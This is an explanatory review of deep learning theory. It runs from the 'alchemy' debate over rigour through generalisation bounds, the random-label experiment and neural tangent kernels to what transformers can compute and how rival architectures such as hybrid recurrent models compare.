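LeCun replied the next day that the comparison was insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that engineers have almost always built things, such as the steam engine, before theorists explained them, because theorists prefer to study simple phenomena until a complicated one becomes useful. He brought up the lost decade in making this argument, and compared keeping to methods with a theory to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere. He added that Rahimi should work on the theory himself if he was unhappy with the state of understanding.

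Six hours later Rahimi replied more softly that he wanted "simple experiments, simple theorems". LeCun agreed that simple theorems are good but doubted that any would be specific to neural networks, just as there is no general formula for the motion of three bodies under gravity.

In the addendum, Rahimi and Recht wrote that they had meant "alchemy" as a description of a method that produces practical results, not as an insult. By rigour they mainly meant better experiments, controlled like those physicists run, and they wanted more justification without less invention. They regretted that nerves had made Rahimi leave out a sentence praising how well batch normalisation works. They also withdrew an example they had used to show that gradient descent is fragile, in which a change in rounding ruined an engineer's training run. The change had rounded Adam's β₂ from 0.999 to 1. With β₂ = 1, Adam's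 running average of squared gradients stays at its initial value of zero, and the program divides by zero. They called this a software bug, less serious than their other examples, in which adding numbers in a different order led training to a very different solution.

The two sides asked for more similar things than the exchange suggests. LeCun's history is a strong argument against rejecting a method because nobody has proved that it works, but not against controlled experiments, which could only have helped neural networks during the years he describes. *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* appeared the following May and is close to what Rahimi and Recht had requested, because its decisive test is a simple experiment on a small image dataset. Santurkar and colleagues cite the speech and thank both men for comments.

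People still disagree about how much simple cases can teach. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a blog post on theoretical computer science, grants that a practical engineer shouldn't wait for theory, but it defends theorists who seek understanding by starting with cases simple enough to analyse and working outwards. The theorem about a single normalised layer illustrates both the value and the limits of this approach.

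### The complaints since

The criticism continued in 2018, when Rahimi and several collaborators documented examples of the problem and suggested remedies in a paper presented at a conference in Vancouver. Hutson (2018), in *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, stressed that their complaint differs from two better-known ones: that researchers can't reproduce each other's results, and that nobody can say how a particular system reached its conclusion. Researchers can reproduce an experiment perfectly and still have no idea why the method worked.

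Lipton and Steinhardt made four complaints that July about machine learning papers, including their own: researchers present speculation as explanation, fail to find out which change produced an improvement, use mathematics to impress, and choose misleading words. Batch normalisation was their main example of the first. They pointed out that Ioffe and Szegedy never say how to measure the change in distribution, and that a later paper nevertheless called internal covariate shift "well-known". The name is also misleading, since statisticians use "covariate shift" only when the inputs change but the correct answer for each input stays the same. Lipton and Steinhardt cited Adam's theorem as an example of mathematics used to impress.

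To support the second complaint, they cited a study of recurrent language models by Melis and colleagues. It found that a series of published improvements credited to new architectures came from better tuning. With equal tuning, a design hardly modified since 1997 did best.

Shazeer's "divine benevolence" looks rather good by these standards, because he doesn't present an intuitive story as an explanation. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that authors ask whether they would rely on an explanation to make predictions or to get a system working. Internal covariate shift does badly on this test, since it wrongly predicts that Santurkar's noisy network would train poorly.

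They also considered the argument that higher standards could slow progress. SGD takes rough steps but reaches a good solution sooner than a method that computes each gradient exactly, and perhaps a field also progresses faster when it publishes quickly and carelessly. They replied that most of what they asked for takes only a few extra days of experiments, and that many of the papers behind deep learning's success were careful empirical studies.

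The first complaint still applies in 2026. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) presents internal covariate shift as the problem that both batch normalisation and the transformer's layer normalisation solve. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) likewise teaches that without batch normalisation the later layers have to keep adjusting to changing inputs. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) does better by giving both accounts, calling them complementary and noting that smoothing is easier to test. Three textbooks are too few to show how common the habit is, but they do show that a disputed explanation can still be taught eight years after its main test.

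Researchers have made more progress on finding the sources of improvements. The recent work on Adam varies the mini-batch size, the data and the architecture separately, which is the kind of controlled experiment Rahimi and Recht wanted. So far it has made the question more precise but has not settled it.

Batch normalisation isn't fully understood either. *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (2025) lists further effects that researchers have studied, including its influence on how easily small, deliberate changes to an image can fool a network. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) reports that new architectures increasingly use a simpler normalisation that doesn't subtract the mean. Subtracting the mean unintentionally kept a network's weights from drifting steadily towards negative values, and the drift is likely to return without that step.

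## Why do such large networks generalise at all?

Batch normalisation and Adam mainly help training reach a low loss. Generalisation is a separate puzzle. Many successful networks have far more parameters than training examples, and classical learning theory gave no reason to expect such networks to generalise.

### The classical guarantee

Classical learning theory bounds the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data. The simplest bound starts with a single fixed rule for labelling images. If the n training examples are independent, the chance that the rule's true error exceeds its error on those examples by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). But training picks a rule after using the examples, so the guarantee has to cover every rule it could have picked. With N possible rules, the chance that at least one of them breaks the limit is at most N times as large.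 Setting that chance to δ and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √((log N + log 1/δ)/2n)

The gap grows with the richness of the model class, measured here by N, and shrinks with more data. With 50,000 examples, 1,000 possible rules and δ = 0.05, it is at most one percentage point.

For an image network with 1,649,402 parameters, each stored in 32 bits, N is 2 to the power of about 52.8 million, and the bound guarantees only that the gap is at most 19. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless, or what theorists call "vacuous". It would guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 only if the network had no more than about 45 parameters.

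Theorists also had finer measures of richness. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that a class of models can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity measures how closely, on average, the best model in the class can match random labels. Neural networks looked far too rich by both measures. Lawrence Chan, who entered the field as a student in early 2016, recalls in *The paper that killed deep learning theory* that researchers were still cautiously optimistic. They hoped to show that the networks people train in practice are simple in some sense, and to derive useful bounds from that simplicity.

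### The random-label experiment

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every training label in CIFAR10 with a random one, leaving no pattern linking the photographs to their labels. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. They then trained several standard networks on the randomly labelled data, using the same settings as for the true labels.

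| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| The same without batch normalisation | 1.65 million | 82.00% | 100% | 10.12% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three plain hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
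| One plain hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly and then did no better than guessing on new photographs. They could also fit images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2 per cent of about 1.28 million random labels without retuning.

These results imply that the Rademacher complexity of such networks is about as large as it can be, so the bound based on it is trivial. The bound based on the VC dimension is trivial for much the same reason. The results also rule out an explanation based on uniform stability, which measures how much a trained model can change when one training example changes. Uniform stability doesn't depend on the labels, so it is the same for the network that scored 85.75 per cent and the one that scored 9.78 per cent. More generally, the architecture and the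 training algorithm can't by themselves explain why one network generalised and the other didn't, because both were the same in the two cases.

Zhang and colleagues also tested regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage overfitting, such as dropout or a penalty on large parameters. It was neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation. The small Inception network scored 89.05 per cent with random cropping and a parameter penalty, only a few points better than without them. On ImageNet, a network with dropout and the penalty still fitted 91.18 per cent of the random labels. Regularisation does help, though, as removing all of it on ImageNet lowered test accuracy with true labels from 77.84 to 59.80 per cent.

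A short proof in the same paper makes the memorisation less surprising. It shows that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n distinct examples with d entries each. The network first projects the examples onto a line. Each hidden unit outputs zero up to a threshold and rises after it. The thresholds sit between neighbouring examples, so the leftmost example activates only the first unit, the next activates the first two, and so on. The output weights can therefore be set one at a time, each to fit the next example's label. For CIFAR10, with colour images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels, 102,352 parameters are enough.

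Chan reports that training on random labels took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as training on true ones. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) uses the experiment to separate optimisation from generalisation, because training can succeed completely when there is nothing to generalise. So what makes these networks easy to train doesn't explain why they do well on new data.

### Simple solutions among many

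If a network can fit anything, how well it generalises must depend on which of the many possible fits training reaches. The same problem is easy to solve for linear models. Suppose the only training example is (1, 2) and the correct output is 5. The weights (5, 0), (−1, 3) and (1, 2) all fit it exactly. Gradient descent that starts from zero can move the weights only in the direction of the example, so it stops at (1, 2), which has the smallest sum of squares of any solution. Researchers call this tendency an implicit bias because it isn't written into the loss.

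Zhang and colleagues pointed out this bias but found that it explains little by itself. Their linear method fitted a set of handwritten digits exactly and got 1.2 per cent of new digits wrong, with a solution of size 220. Preprocessing the images halved the error rate to 0.6 per cent but raised the size to 390.

The same bias accounts for double descent. As a model gains parameters, its test error often falls, rises as the model becomes just able to fit the training data exactly, and then falls again. An example is a linear model with p independent standard normal features, trained on 100 examples whose labels contain noise of variance 1. On average, fitting the noise adds p/(99 − p) to the test error when p is below 99, and 100/(p − 101) when p is above 101 and training picks the solution with the smallest weights. The added error is about 1 for 50 features, 10 for 90, 11 for 110, 1 for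 200 and 0.1 for 1,000. Near 100 features, there are so few solutions to choose from that fitting the noise takes large weights. With 1,000 features, small adjustments to many weights are enough. The formulas leave out any error in fitting the signal, so the larger model isn't necessarily better overall.

Belkin and colleagues made double descent famous in 2019. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) traces it back to at least 1989 and notes that the 2019 paper also showed it in random forests, which are not neural networks.

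Benign overfitting is the ability to fit noisy data perfectly and still predict well. Wilson reproduces it with a polynomial that has terms up to x¹⁵⁰ and a penalty that grows with the power of x. If the data lie near a simple curve, the model uses mostly the low powers, and uses the high ones only as much as necessary to fit what is left. It can also fit pure noise. He also repeats the CIFAR10 experiment with a Gaussian process, an older statistical method, which fits partly random labels exactly and still does reasonably well on new photographs. The overfitting is only relatively benign, because accuracy on new photographs falls steadily as the share of random labels grows, for both the neural network and the Gaussian process.

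The source of a deep network's bias is less clear. Wilson cites two experiments against the popular view that it comes from the noise in stochastic gradient descent. Geiping and colleagues found that computing each gradient from the full dataset, which removes the noise from sampling batches, worked nearly as well. Chiang and colleagues picked parameters at random until the loss was low, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. Random guessing is impractical for a large model, so the second result can only come from small problems.

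Wilson's own answer is that solutions that generalise take up more of the parameter space. They tend to be flat, meaning that the parameters can change a little without raising the loss much, and adding parameters increases the volume of flat solutions faster than the volume of other solutions. This is plausible, but flatness is an imperfect measure, because rescaling a network's parameters can make a solution look less flat without changing the function the network computes. Wilson acknowledges this, and calls it an open question why larger models seem biased towards simpler solutions.

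### Bounds from compression

A change to the classical bound lets it take account of simplicity. Before looking at the data, give every rule h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √((log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ)/2n)

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes that this bound reduces to the classical one if all N rules have the same weight. The weights can instead favour rules with short descriptions. For a network that compresses to a file of C bits, log 1/P(h) is then at most C log 2 + 2 log C, so the bound depends on the network's compressed size, not its number of parameters.

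With 50,000 examples, a network that compresses to 8,000 bits has a gap of at most 24 percentage points. A network that has memorised random labels must store 50,000 random choices among ten classes, which takes about 166,000 bits. The bound is then 107 percentage points, which guarantees nothing because the gap can't exceed 100. No valid bound could be much lower, since the real gap in the random-label experiment was about 90 points. The compression bound therefore distinguishes the two cases, unlike the measures that the experiment ruled out.

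Wilson reports an impressively tight bound of this type from 2022, which limits the error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6 per cent on CIFAR10. However, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, including Wilson, acknowledge in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) that the best bounds for image networks depend on heavily altering the training to improve the bound. These bounds don't cover networks trained in the ordinary way.

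### Infinitely wide networks

Other theorists have tried to solve the training process itself, by studying networks whose layers are infinitely wide. As long as the parameters θ stay close to their starting values θ₀, the output of a network f is nearly a linear function of them:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f(x; θ₀) is the list of rates at which the output for input x changes with each parameter. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how similar two inputs are by the dot product of their lists:

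K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

If K(x, x′) is large, a training step that raises the output for x also raises it for x′. For squared error and very small steps, the list e of errors on the training examples changes at the rate −ηKe, where K is now the matrix of similarities between all pairs of examples. Suppose there are two examples, each with a similarity of 2 to itself and 1 to the other. If both outputs are too high by the same amount, the errors shrink at the rate 3η. If one is too high and the other equally too low, the errors shrink at the rate η, so the network learns what the examples have in common three times as fast as it learns to separate them.

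This makes training solvable. The linear approximation has a convex loss, and all the errors shrink to zero unless some combination of them shrinks at a rate of zero. One proposed explanation of gated layers also relies on this kernel.

A very wide network has so many parameters that each one stays close to its starting value during training. In the NTK version of a network with N hidden units, the output is the sum over all the units divided by √N. If every unit's parameters move by s in a helpful direction, the output changes by about N × s/√N = s√N. To change the output by 1, each parameter needs to move by only about 1/√N, or 0.01 for 10,000 units. As N grows, this movement shrinks towards zero, and the linear approximation becomes exact.

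For the same reason, the network learns no new features. A feature is whatever a hidden unit responds to, and a unit whose parameters have barely moved still responds to what it responded to at its random start. Training only changes how these fixed features are combined. Wilson illustrates what is missing with a network that estimates which way a face is turned. Two faces at the same angle may have very different pixels, and an ordinary network learns to represent them similarly. In the NTK limit, the similarity between them is fixed before training begins. Chan reports in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* that ordinary networks have outperformed their own tangent kernels.

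Dividing the sum by N instead of √N gives a different limit, called mean-field. If every unit's parameters move by s, the output now changes by only about s. To change the output by about 1, the parameters therefore have to move by about 1, which changes the features. The kernel changes with them, so the simple equation for the errors no longer determines the outcome. Theorists instead track how the distribution of the units' parameters shifts during training. Several groups worked this out around 2018, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

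Greg Yang later developed a framework for deep networks that includes both limits as special cases. He used it to derive the maximal-update parameterisation, a recipe for scaling each layer's starting values and step size so that features still change during training as the network gets wider. Engineers can then find a good step size on a small network and reuse it on a large one. Chan describes this as perhaps the clearest practical application of modern deep learning theory. But it concerns how to set up training, and he doubts that this line of work addresses why large networks generalise.

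### Did the 2016 paper end classical theory?

Chan wrote in an April 2026 essay that Zhang and colleagues arguably killed classical deep learning theory, meaning the attempt to explain deep networks through generalisation bounds. He admits that this is an exaggeration and that other theoretical approaches survived. Wilson had argued in 2025 that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did." In his view, the random-label experiment refuted only certain measures of richness, and bounds that weight the rules by simplicity had existed for decades.

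The two disagree about later work, but they agree that the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity don't explain why deep networks generalise. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) likewise calls bounds over the entire parameter space vacuous for networks with too many parameters.

Zhang and colleagues had not ruled out bounds that depend on the trained network, and theorists soon proposed some based on the size of its weights and how confidently it classifies the training data. In *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, Chan describes how Nagarajan and Kolter tested these bounds in 2019. When they trained small networks on more handwritten digits, the test error fell, as expected, but the bounds rose.

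Nagarajan and Kolter also constructed a case in which this type of bound must fail. Each input to a linear classifier has a few entries that carry a signal and many that are random noise. After one step of training, the classifier has picked up both the signal and the noise of its training examples. New examples have different noise, which nearly cancels out, so the classifier gets them right. Reversing the noise in every training example while keeping the signal produces a dataset that was exactly as likely to come up as the original. With the right balance of signal and noise, the classifier gets every example in this altered dataset wrong. A bound that holds for every classifier on nearly every dataset has to cover such cases, so it can't guarantee a gap much smaller than 1.

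This is a strong result against uniform bounds. Chan extends it to much of the older work on weighted bounds, because Nagarajan and Kolter showed that many of those bounds imply a uniform one. Wilson can reply that compression bounds give informative numbers for real networks, which is true for networks that compress well.

I'd put the remaining disagreement down to what each of them wants from a theory.

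A compression bound, which uses a file size measured after training, can certify that a particular network generalises. It doesn't explain why training found a compressible network, and Wilson agrees that this is poorly understood. He is right that a model can fit noisy data perfectly and still predict well, and that neither this nor double descent is unique to neural networks. Chan is right that nobody can yet derive how well a deep network will generalise from the data and the training method. A few days later he wrote more warmly about the work on infinitely wide networks, but he did not withdraw that point.

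### Language models

For linear models the main facts are settled. Theorists can identify which solution gradient descent reaches, calculate when fitting noise does little harm, and predict where the peak of double descent will be. Much less of this applies to language models, partly because their situation is different.

Many language models have fewer parameters than training examples, if each token counts as an example. DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, according to *EfficientLLM* (2025). The small Inception network, by contrast, had 33 parameters per photograph. With 32 bits per parameter, the classical formula would limit Chinchilla's gap to about 0.74, compared with 19 for Inception, but this is still far too loose to be useful.

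The formula also assumes independent examples, but the tokens in a text depend on one another. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) avoided this by treating whole documents as the examples, and gave the first informative bounds for language models. But the models had to be so heavily compressed that they wrote ungrammatical text. Lotfi and colleagues then proved a bound that works for dependent tokens, and applied it to Meta's LLaMA 2 models after rounding their parameters to 2 bits each. The bounds below are on how often the model's first choice of next token is wrong.

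| Model | Error at most |
|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, 7 billion parameters | 47.50% |
| LLaMA 2, 13 billion | 47.85% |
| LLaMA 2, 70 billion | 58.26% |
| Random guessing | 99.99% |

These are informative guarantees for models that write good text. They get worse with size, even though larger models fit the text better, because a larger model makes a larger file. With 1.2 trillion tokens of text, the penalty for file size is roughly 6 percentage points for the smallest model and 20 for the largest. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) derived bounds that improve with size when the data grows in step with the model. Other recent bounds are much weaker. For example, *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) shows that the loss of GPT-2 Small is at most 14.84, where random guessing gives 15.62.

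The guarantee from Lotfi and colleagues is also narrow. It covers new continuations of contexts already in the dataset, but not new contexts. They argue that it is still meaningful because most contexts have many possible continuations. A quantity similar to the one in their bound also closely tracked the performance of GPT-2 models on other tasks.

Language models also differ from the image networks of 2016 in a more basic way, because developers often train them on most of their text only about once. The model therefore predicts each passage before training on it, and unless the passage copies an earlier one, the training loss is close to a test on new text. A small gap between the two needs little explanation. A theory would instead have to explain why the loss on new text falls as fast as it does, when so many other functions would fit the text so far, and why the model also performs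 well on prompts unlike anything in its training data.

Theorists are still extending the bounds. In *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Li and Xu (2026) claim a theory of generalisation for networks that learn features, but it covers fully connected networks, which have no attention layers. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) covers transformers, and finds that for a fixed number of training tokens, a few long texts are sometimes exponentially more efficient than many short ones.

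## What, if anything, is special about the transformer?

Most of these results about generalisation don't depend on attention, so they can't explain why the transformer displaced other designs. Theorists have also worked out what transformers can and can't compute, but their theorems give little reason to prefer the transformer. Engineers' tests against rival designs give stronger reasons, but they are hard to interpret.

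### What a transformer can represent

In *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019) studied functions that turn one sequence of vectors into another of the same length. They proved that if such a function is continuous and its inputs are bounded, some transformer can approximate it as closely as you like, on average over the inputs. The transformer needs position vectors for this.

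The proof uses the two kinds of layer for different purposes. In the sentences "I am happy" and "I am Bob", the word "I" starts with the same vector, but the function may map it to a different output in each. The attention layers give each word a number that is unique to that word in that sentence. The feed-forward layers then convert each number into the required output, much as a lookup table would.

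The table is enormous. If the input is ten numbers between 0 and 1, each rounded down to one decimal place, there are ten billion possible inputs, and the construction needs on the order of 100 billion layers. Yun and colleagues point out that this growth can't be avoided in the worst case, because a function that is only required to be continuous can have an unrelated output for every cell of the grid. So we can learn very little from the theorem about networks with a hundred layers.

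Universal approximation isn't unique to the transformer. Theorists proved decades ago that a network with one sufficiently wide hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain, and *Transformers Are Universally Consistent* (2025) cites a similar proof for convolutional networks.

### What a single pass cannot compute

Suppose five numbered cups stand in a row, and a text lists a series of swaps, such as "swap the second and fourth". The task is to give the final order. A person would update the order after every swap, but a transformer that answers immediately has only a fixed number of layers, no matter how long the list is.

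Merrill and Sabharwal turned this into a theorem in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022). They proved that if the number of digits in a transformer's arithmetic grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of a fixed depth can solve these problems with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Each gate checks whether at least, or at most, a given number of its inputs are 1. One gate can take a majority vote among a million bits, but theorists widely conjecture that no such circuits can follow the cups through arbitrarily long lists, as *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) notes. Under similar conjectures, a transformer can't always tell in a single pass whether a set of rules such as "if A and B, then C" leads from given facts to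 a given conclusion. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the theorem to far higher precision than anyone would use.

The limit matters less in practice than this suggests, because it concerns exact answers on inputs of unlimited length. In the cups example, two successive swaps amount to one rearrangement, and so do two successive rearrangements. A network can therefore combine the list in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one rearrangement remains. This takes ten rounds for a list of 1,000 swaps and 20 for a list of a million. If each layer performs one round, a hundred-layer model has enough layers for any list it will ever receive. The theorem (with the conjecture) implies only that no fixed number of layers is enough for every list. Theorists know of no similar shortcut for the if-then rules.

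Transformers can also get around the limit by writing down intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. If the model writes out the order of the cups after each swap, it can use that order to work out the next one. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out how much this helps for an input of n tokens. The table assumes the usual conjectures.

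| Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little more, if anything |
| Proportional to n | Anything that requires a fixed number of states, such as the cups |
| Proportional to n² | Whether a chain of one-way links leads from one point to another |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in time bounded by a power of n |

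With no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reviews these results.

The transformer simulates the machine by writing one token for each step. Memory is the difficult part, because the transformer has to find where it last wrote to a cell of the tape before it can read that cell. It can count the machine's moves by averaging over earlier positions, but averaging divides the count by the number of positions, so cell 3 appears as 0.3 at position 10 and as 0.6 at position 5. Merrill and Sabharwal solved this by putting 1 divided by the position next to each average and normalising. The vectors (0.3, 0.1, −0.3, −0.1) and (0.6, 0.2, −0.6, −0.2) both become (0.67, 0.22, −0.67, −0.22), so the query matches the key whenever the cells are the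 same. Their proof uses idealised attention and a slightly more general form of normalisation than real models have.

None of these theorems involves training, and gradient descent can miss a solution that exists, as it did in the earlier example of fitting three points. Some parameters would let a model track the cups perfectly, but training may find only ones that are nearly right. If a model writes each step correctly 99.9 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets through 1,000 swaps without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. A theorem of this kind can show that a design will fail at a task, but a positive result shows only that suitable parameters exist.

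### Why attention needs the other parts

The 2017 ablations never removed the residual connections or the feed-forward layers. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is Not All You Need*, proved that without them, stacking attention layers can make the vectors at different positions more and more similar, until the network can't distinguish one token from another. This happens because an attention layer outputs weighted averages, which tend to be more alike than the things averaged.

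This happens very quickly. Suppose the vectors at different positions differ by about r. Softmax ignores anything that raises all of a position's scores equally. After removing that, the scores vary from one query to another by only about r², because each variation is the product of a difference between queries and a difference between keys. All the positions therefore use almost the same weights, and their averages differ by only about r² × r = r³. Ignoring constants, a difference of 0.5 falls to 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two, and less than a hundred-millionth after three. The full theorem, for L layers with H heads each, is

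‖res(output)‖ ≤ (4βH/√d_k)^((3^L − 1)/2) ‖res(input)‖^(3^L)

where res is what is left after subtracting the vector that all positions share, and β limits the size of the parameters. The bound guarantees a collapse only when the parameters and the initial differences are small enough, but Dong and colleagues observed it more widely.

A residual connection can prevent the collapse by adding each position's previous vector back, which preserves the differences between positions even if all the averages are identical. Feed-forward layers can slow the collapse by stretching small differences. In this analysis, normalisation has no effect on the collapse.

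When the researchers removed the residual connections from three trained language models (BERT, ALBERT and XLNet), the vectors quickly became nearly identical. The feed-forward layers didn't seem to help, but this was not a fair test, because their inputs were now unlike those in training. In a cleaner experiment, they trained a single layer to move two points around a circle, then applied it repeatedly to its own output. With attention alone, the points drifted together, though hardly at all in the widest network. Adding either a feed-forward layer or a residual connection stopped the drift or slowed it drastically.

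So attention depends on parts that get much less credit. One of these, the residual connection, isn't unique to the transformer, since image networks used it before 2017.

### Rivals with the same training

Matched comparisons are better evidence that attention itself matters. Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, retested about 50 variants. They kept the training settings fixed and, with a few exceptions, matched each variant to a standard transformer in either parameter count or computation. Some of their results are below, with the loss on held-out web text.

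| Design | Parameters | Training steps per second | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 223 million | 3.50 | 1.838 |
| With SwiGLU layers | 223 million | 3.53 | 1.789 |
| Switch Transformer | 1,100 million | 3.18 | 1.758 |
| Product key memory | 421 million | 0.25 | 1.798 |
| Evolved Transformer | 217 million | 3.09 | 1.863 |
| Lightweight convolution | 224 million | 4.07 | 1.989 |
| Universal Transformer | 84 million | 0.88 | 2.053 |

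The Switch Transformer has many alternative feed-forward layers and uses only one of them for each token. Product key memory looks up values in a large learned table. The design of the Evolved Transformer came from an automated search. Lightweight convolution replaces attention with a weighted sum of neighbouring positions, with weights that don't depend on the text. The Universal Transformer applies one layer repeatedly.

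Most of the variants brought no meaningful improvement, although their inventors had reported gains. The ones that helped were mainly small changes, such as gated layers, or designs that had more parameters or trained more slowly. Other helpful variants came from the codebase that Fedus and colleagues used for the study, where one of the Transformer's authors had written the transformer implementation. The researchers asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the study's versions, and the six who replied all confirmed that they were correct. The researchers concluded that improvements to the transformer often don't carry over to other code and tasks.

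That study tested each design at roughly one size. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained more than 100 models of ten architecture types across a wide range of sizes. The table again gives the loss on held-out text. The smallest models in it have around 20 million parameters and the largest between 2 and 3 billion.

| Design | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL |
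|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 2.47 | 2.02 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| With gated layers (GEGLU) | 2.35 | 1.97 | 1.71 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 2.04 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| Lightweight convolution | 2.50 | 2.10 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 1.75 |
| MLP-Mixer | – | 2.15 | 1.90 | 1.73 | 1.61 |
| Performer | 2.88 | 2.44 | 2.23 | 2.16 | – |

The best design changed with scale. The Evolved Transformer was slightly ahead of the standard transformer at the smallest size and behind it at every other. Lightweight convolution nearly matched the standard transformer at the smallest size but was far behind at the largest. The Performer, which approximates attention so that computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, improved little with size. The standard transformer was rarely the best at a given size, but its performance rose most steeply with computation,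 although the Universal Transformer's rose more steeply with the number of parameters.

Two networks can predict text equally well but differ greatly in what they can learn from further training. The largest version of the MLP-Mixer, which mixes information between positions using fixed weights, reached a loss of 1.61, the same as the large standard transformer. But after further training on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the MLP-Mixer scored 58.9 and the transformer 78.3. Tay and colleagues suggest that these tests require a model to compare different parts of its input, which convolutions, for example, are poorly equipped to do.

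The gap is much smaller for images. Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2023 that convolutional networks matched vision transformers trained with comparable amounts of computation. Architecture also seems to matter less than one might expect in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Huijie Zhang and colleagues found in 2023 that diffusion models of different designs produce nearly identical images if they train on the same data and start from the same noise. Attention may therefore have an advantage on language that it lacks on images.

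### The return of recurrence

The most serious rivals on language are now recurrent networks of a new kind, usually in combination with attention. Gated DeltaNet is an example. Each head keeps a matrix S as its memory and updates it at every token:

S ← αS(I − 2βkkᵀ) + vkᵀ

The head's output is Sq. As in attention, q, k and v are a query, a key and a value. I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged, and α and β are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the token. The last term stores the value v under the key k. The term with β weakens or reverses what the memory already held under that key, and α makes everything fade.

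This update can follow the cups. If k = (1, −1)/√2 and β is close to 1, the matrix in brackets is close to

| | |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |

which swaps the two columns of the memory. The network can therefore make one swap per token, without writing anything down. Because each update is linear in S, a chip can also combine many updates at once, in the same way as pairs of swaps. Older recurrent networks applied a non-linear function at every step, which ruled this out.

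But the memory has a fixed size, which makes it hard to recall or copy long passages exactly. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a Gated DeltaNet layer in its model stores about 1 megabyte however long the text is, while a comparable full-attention layer stores 128 megabytes for 32,000 tokens. Hybrid models use both kinds of layer. Olmo Hybrid has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer, and the paper compares it with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, using nearly the same settings and up to 6 trillion tokens of text.

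The hybrid reached the same loss on web text as Olmo 3 with 35 per cent fewer tokens, and the same score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, with 49 per cent fewer. The table shows scores after the main stage of training, except for the last row, which shows scores after further training on long texts, with both models using the same method of handling positions.

| Test | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
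|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 |
| Multiple choice, science and technology | 64.0 | 67.4 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 71.9 | 75.5 |
| General question answering | 68.5 | 66.8 |
| Finding and using information in 64,000 tokens | 70.9 | 76.9 |

The hybrid later also led in code and question answering, but by then the two models were being trained differently. The developers' headline score of 85.0 for long texts also reflects a different way of handling positions.

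This is good evidence that a pure transformer isn't the best design at this size. But it doesn't show that recurrence beats full attention, because the layers that Merrill and colleagues replaced used sliding-window attention, in which each position can draw on only the most recent 4,096 tokens. The hybrid kept full attention in the remaining quarter of its layers.

*Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) compares purely recurrent models with hybrids that include attention layers, using the same training recipe for every model. On a set of common-sense tests, the recurrent version of the new design averaged 53.11 and the hybrid 53.97. For the original Gated DeltaNet, the averages were 52.07 and 52.25. Attention added less than a point in both cases, but these short questions don't test the recall of long passages, where recurrence is weakest.

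An older experiment also supports combining attention with convolution. Yun and colleagues replaced the first one or two attention layers of BERT with convolutions and got better results, but replacing more layers made the results worse.

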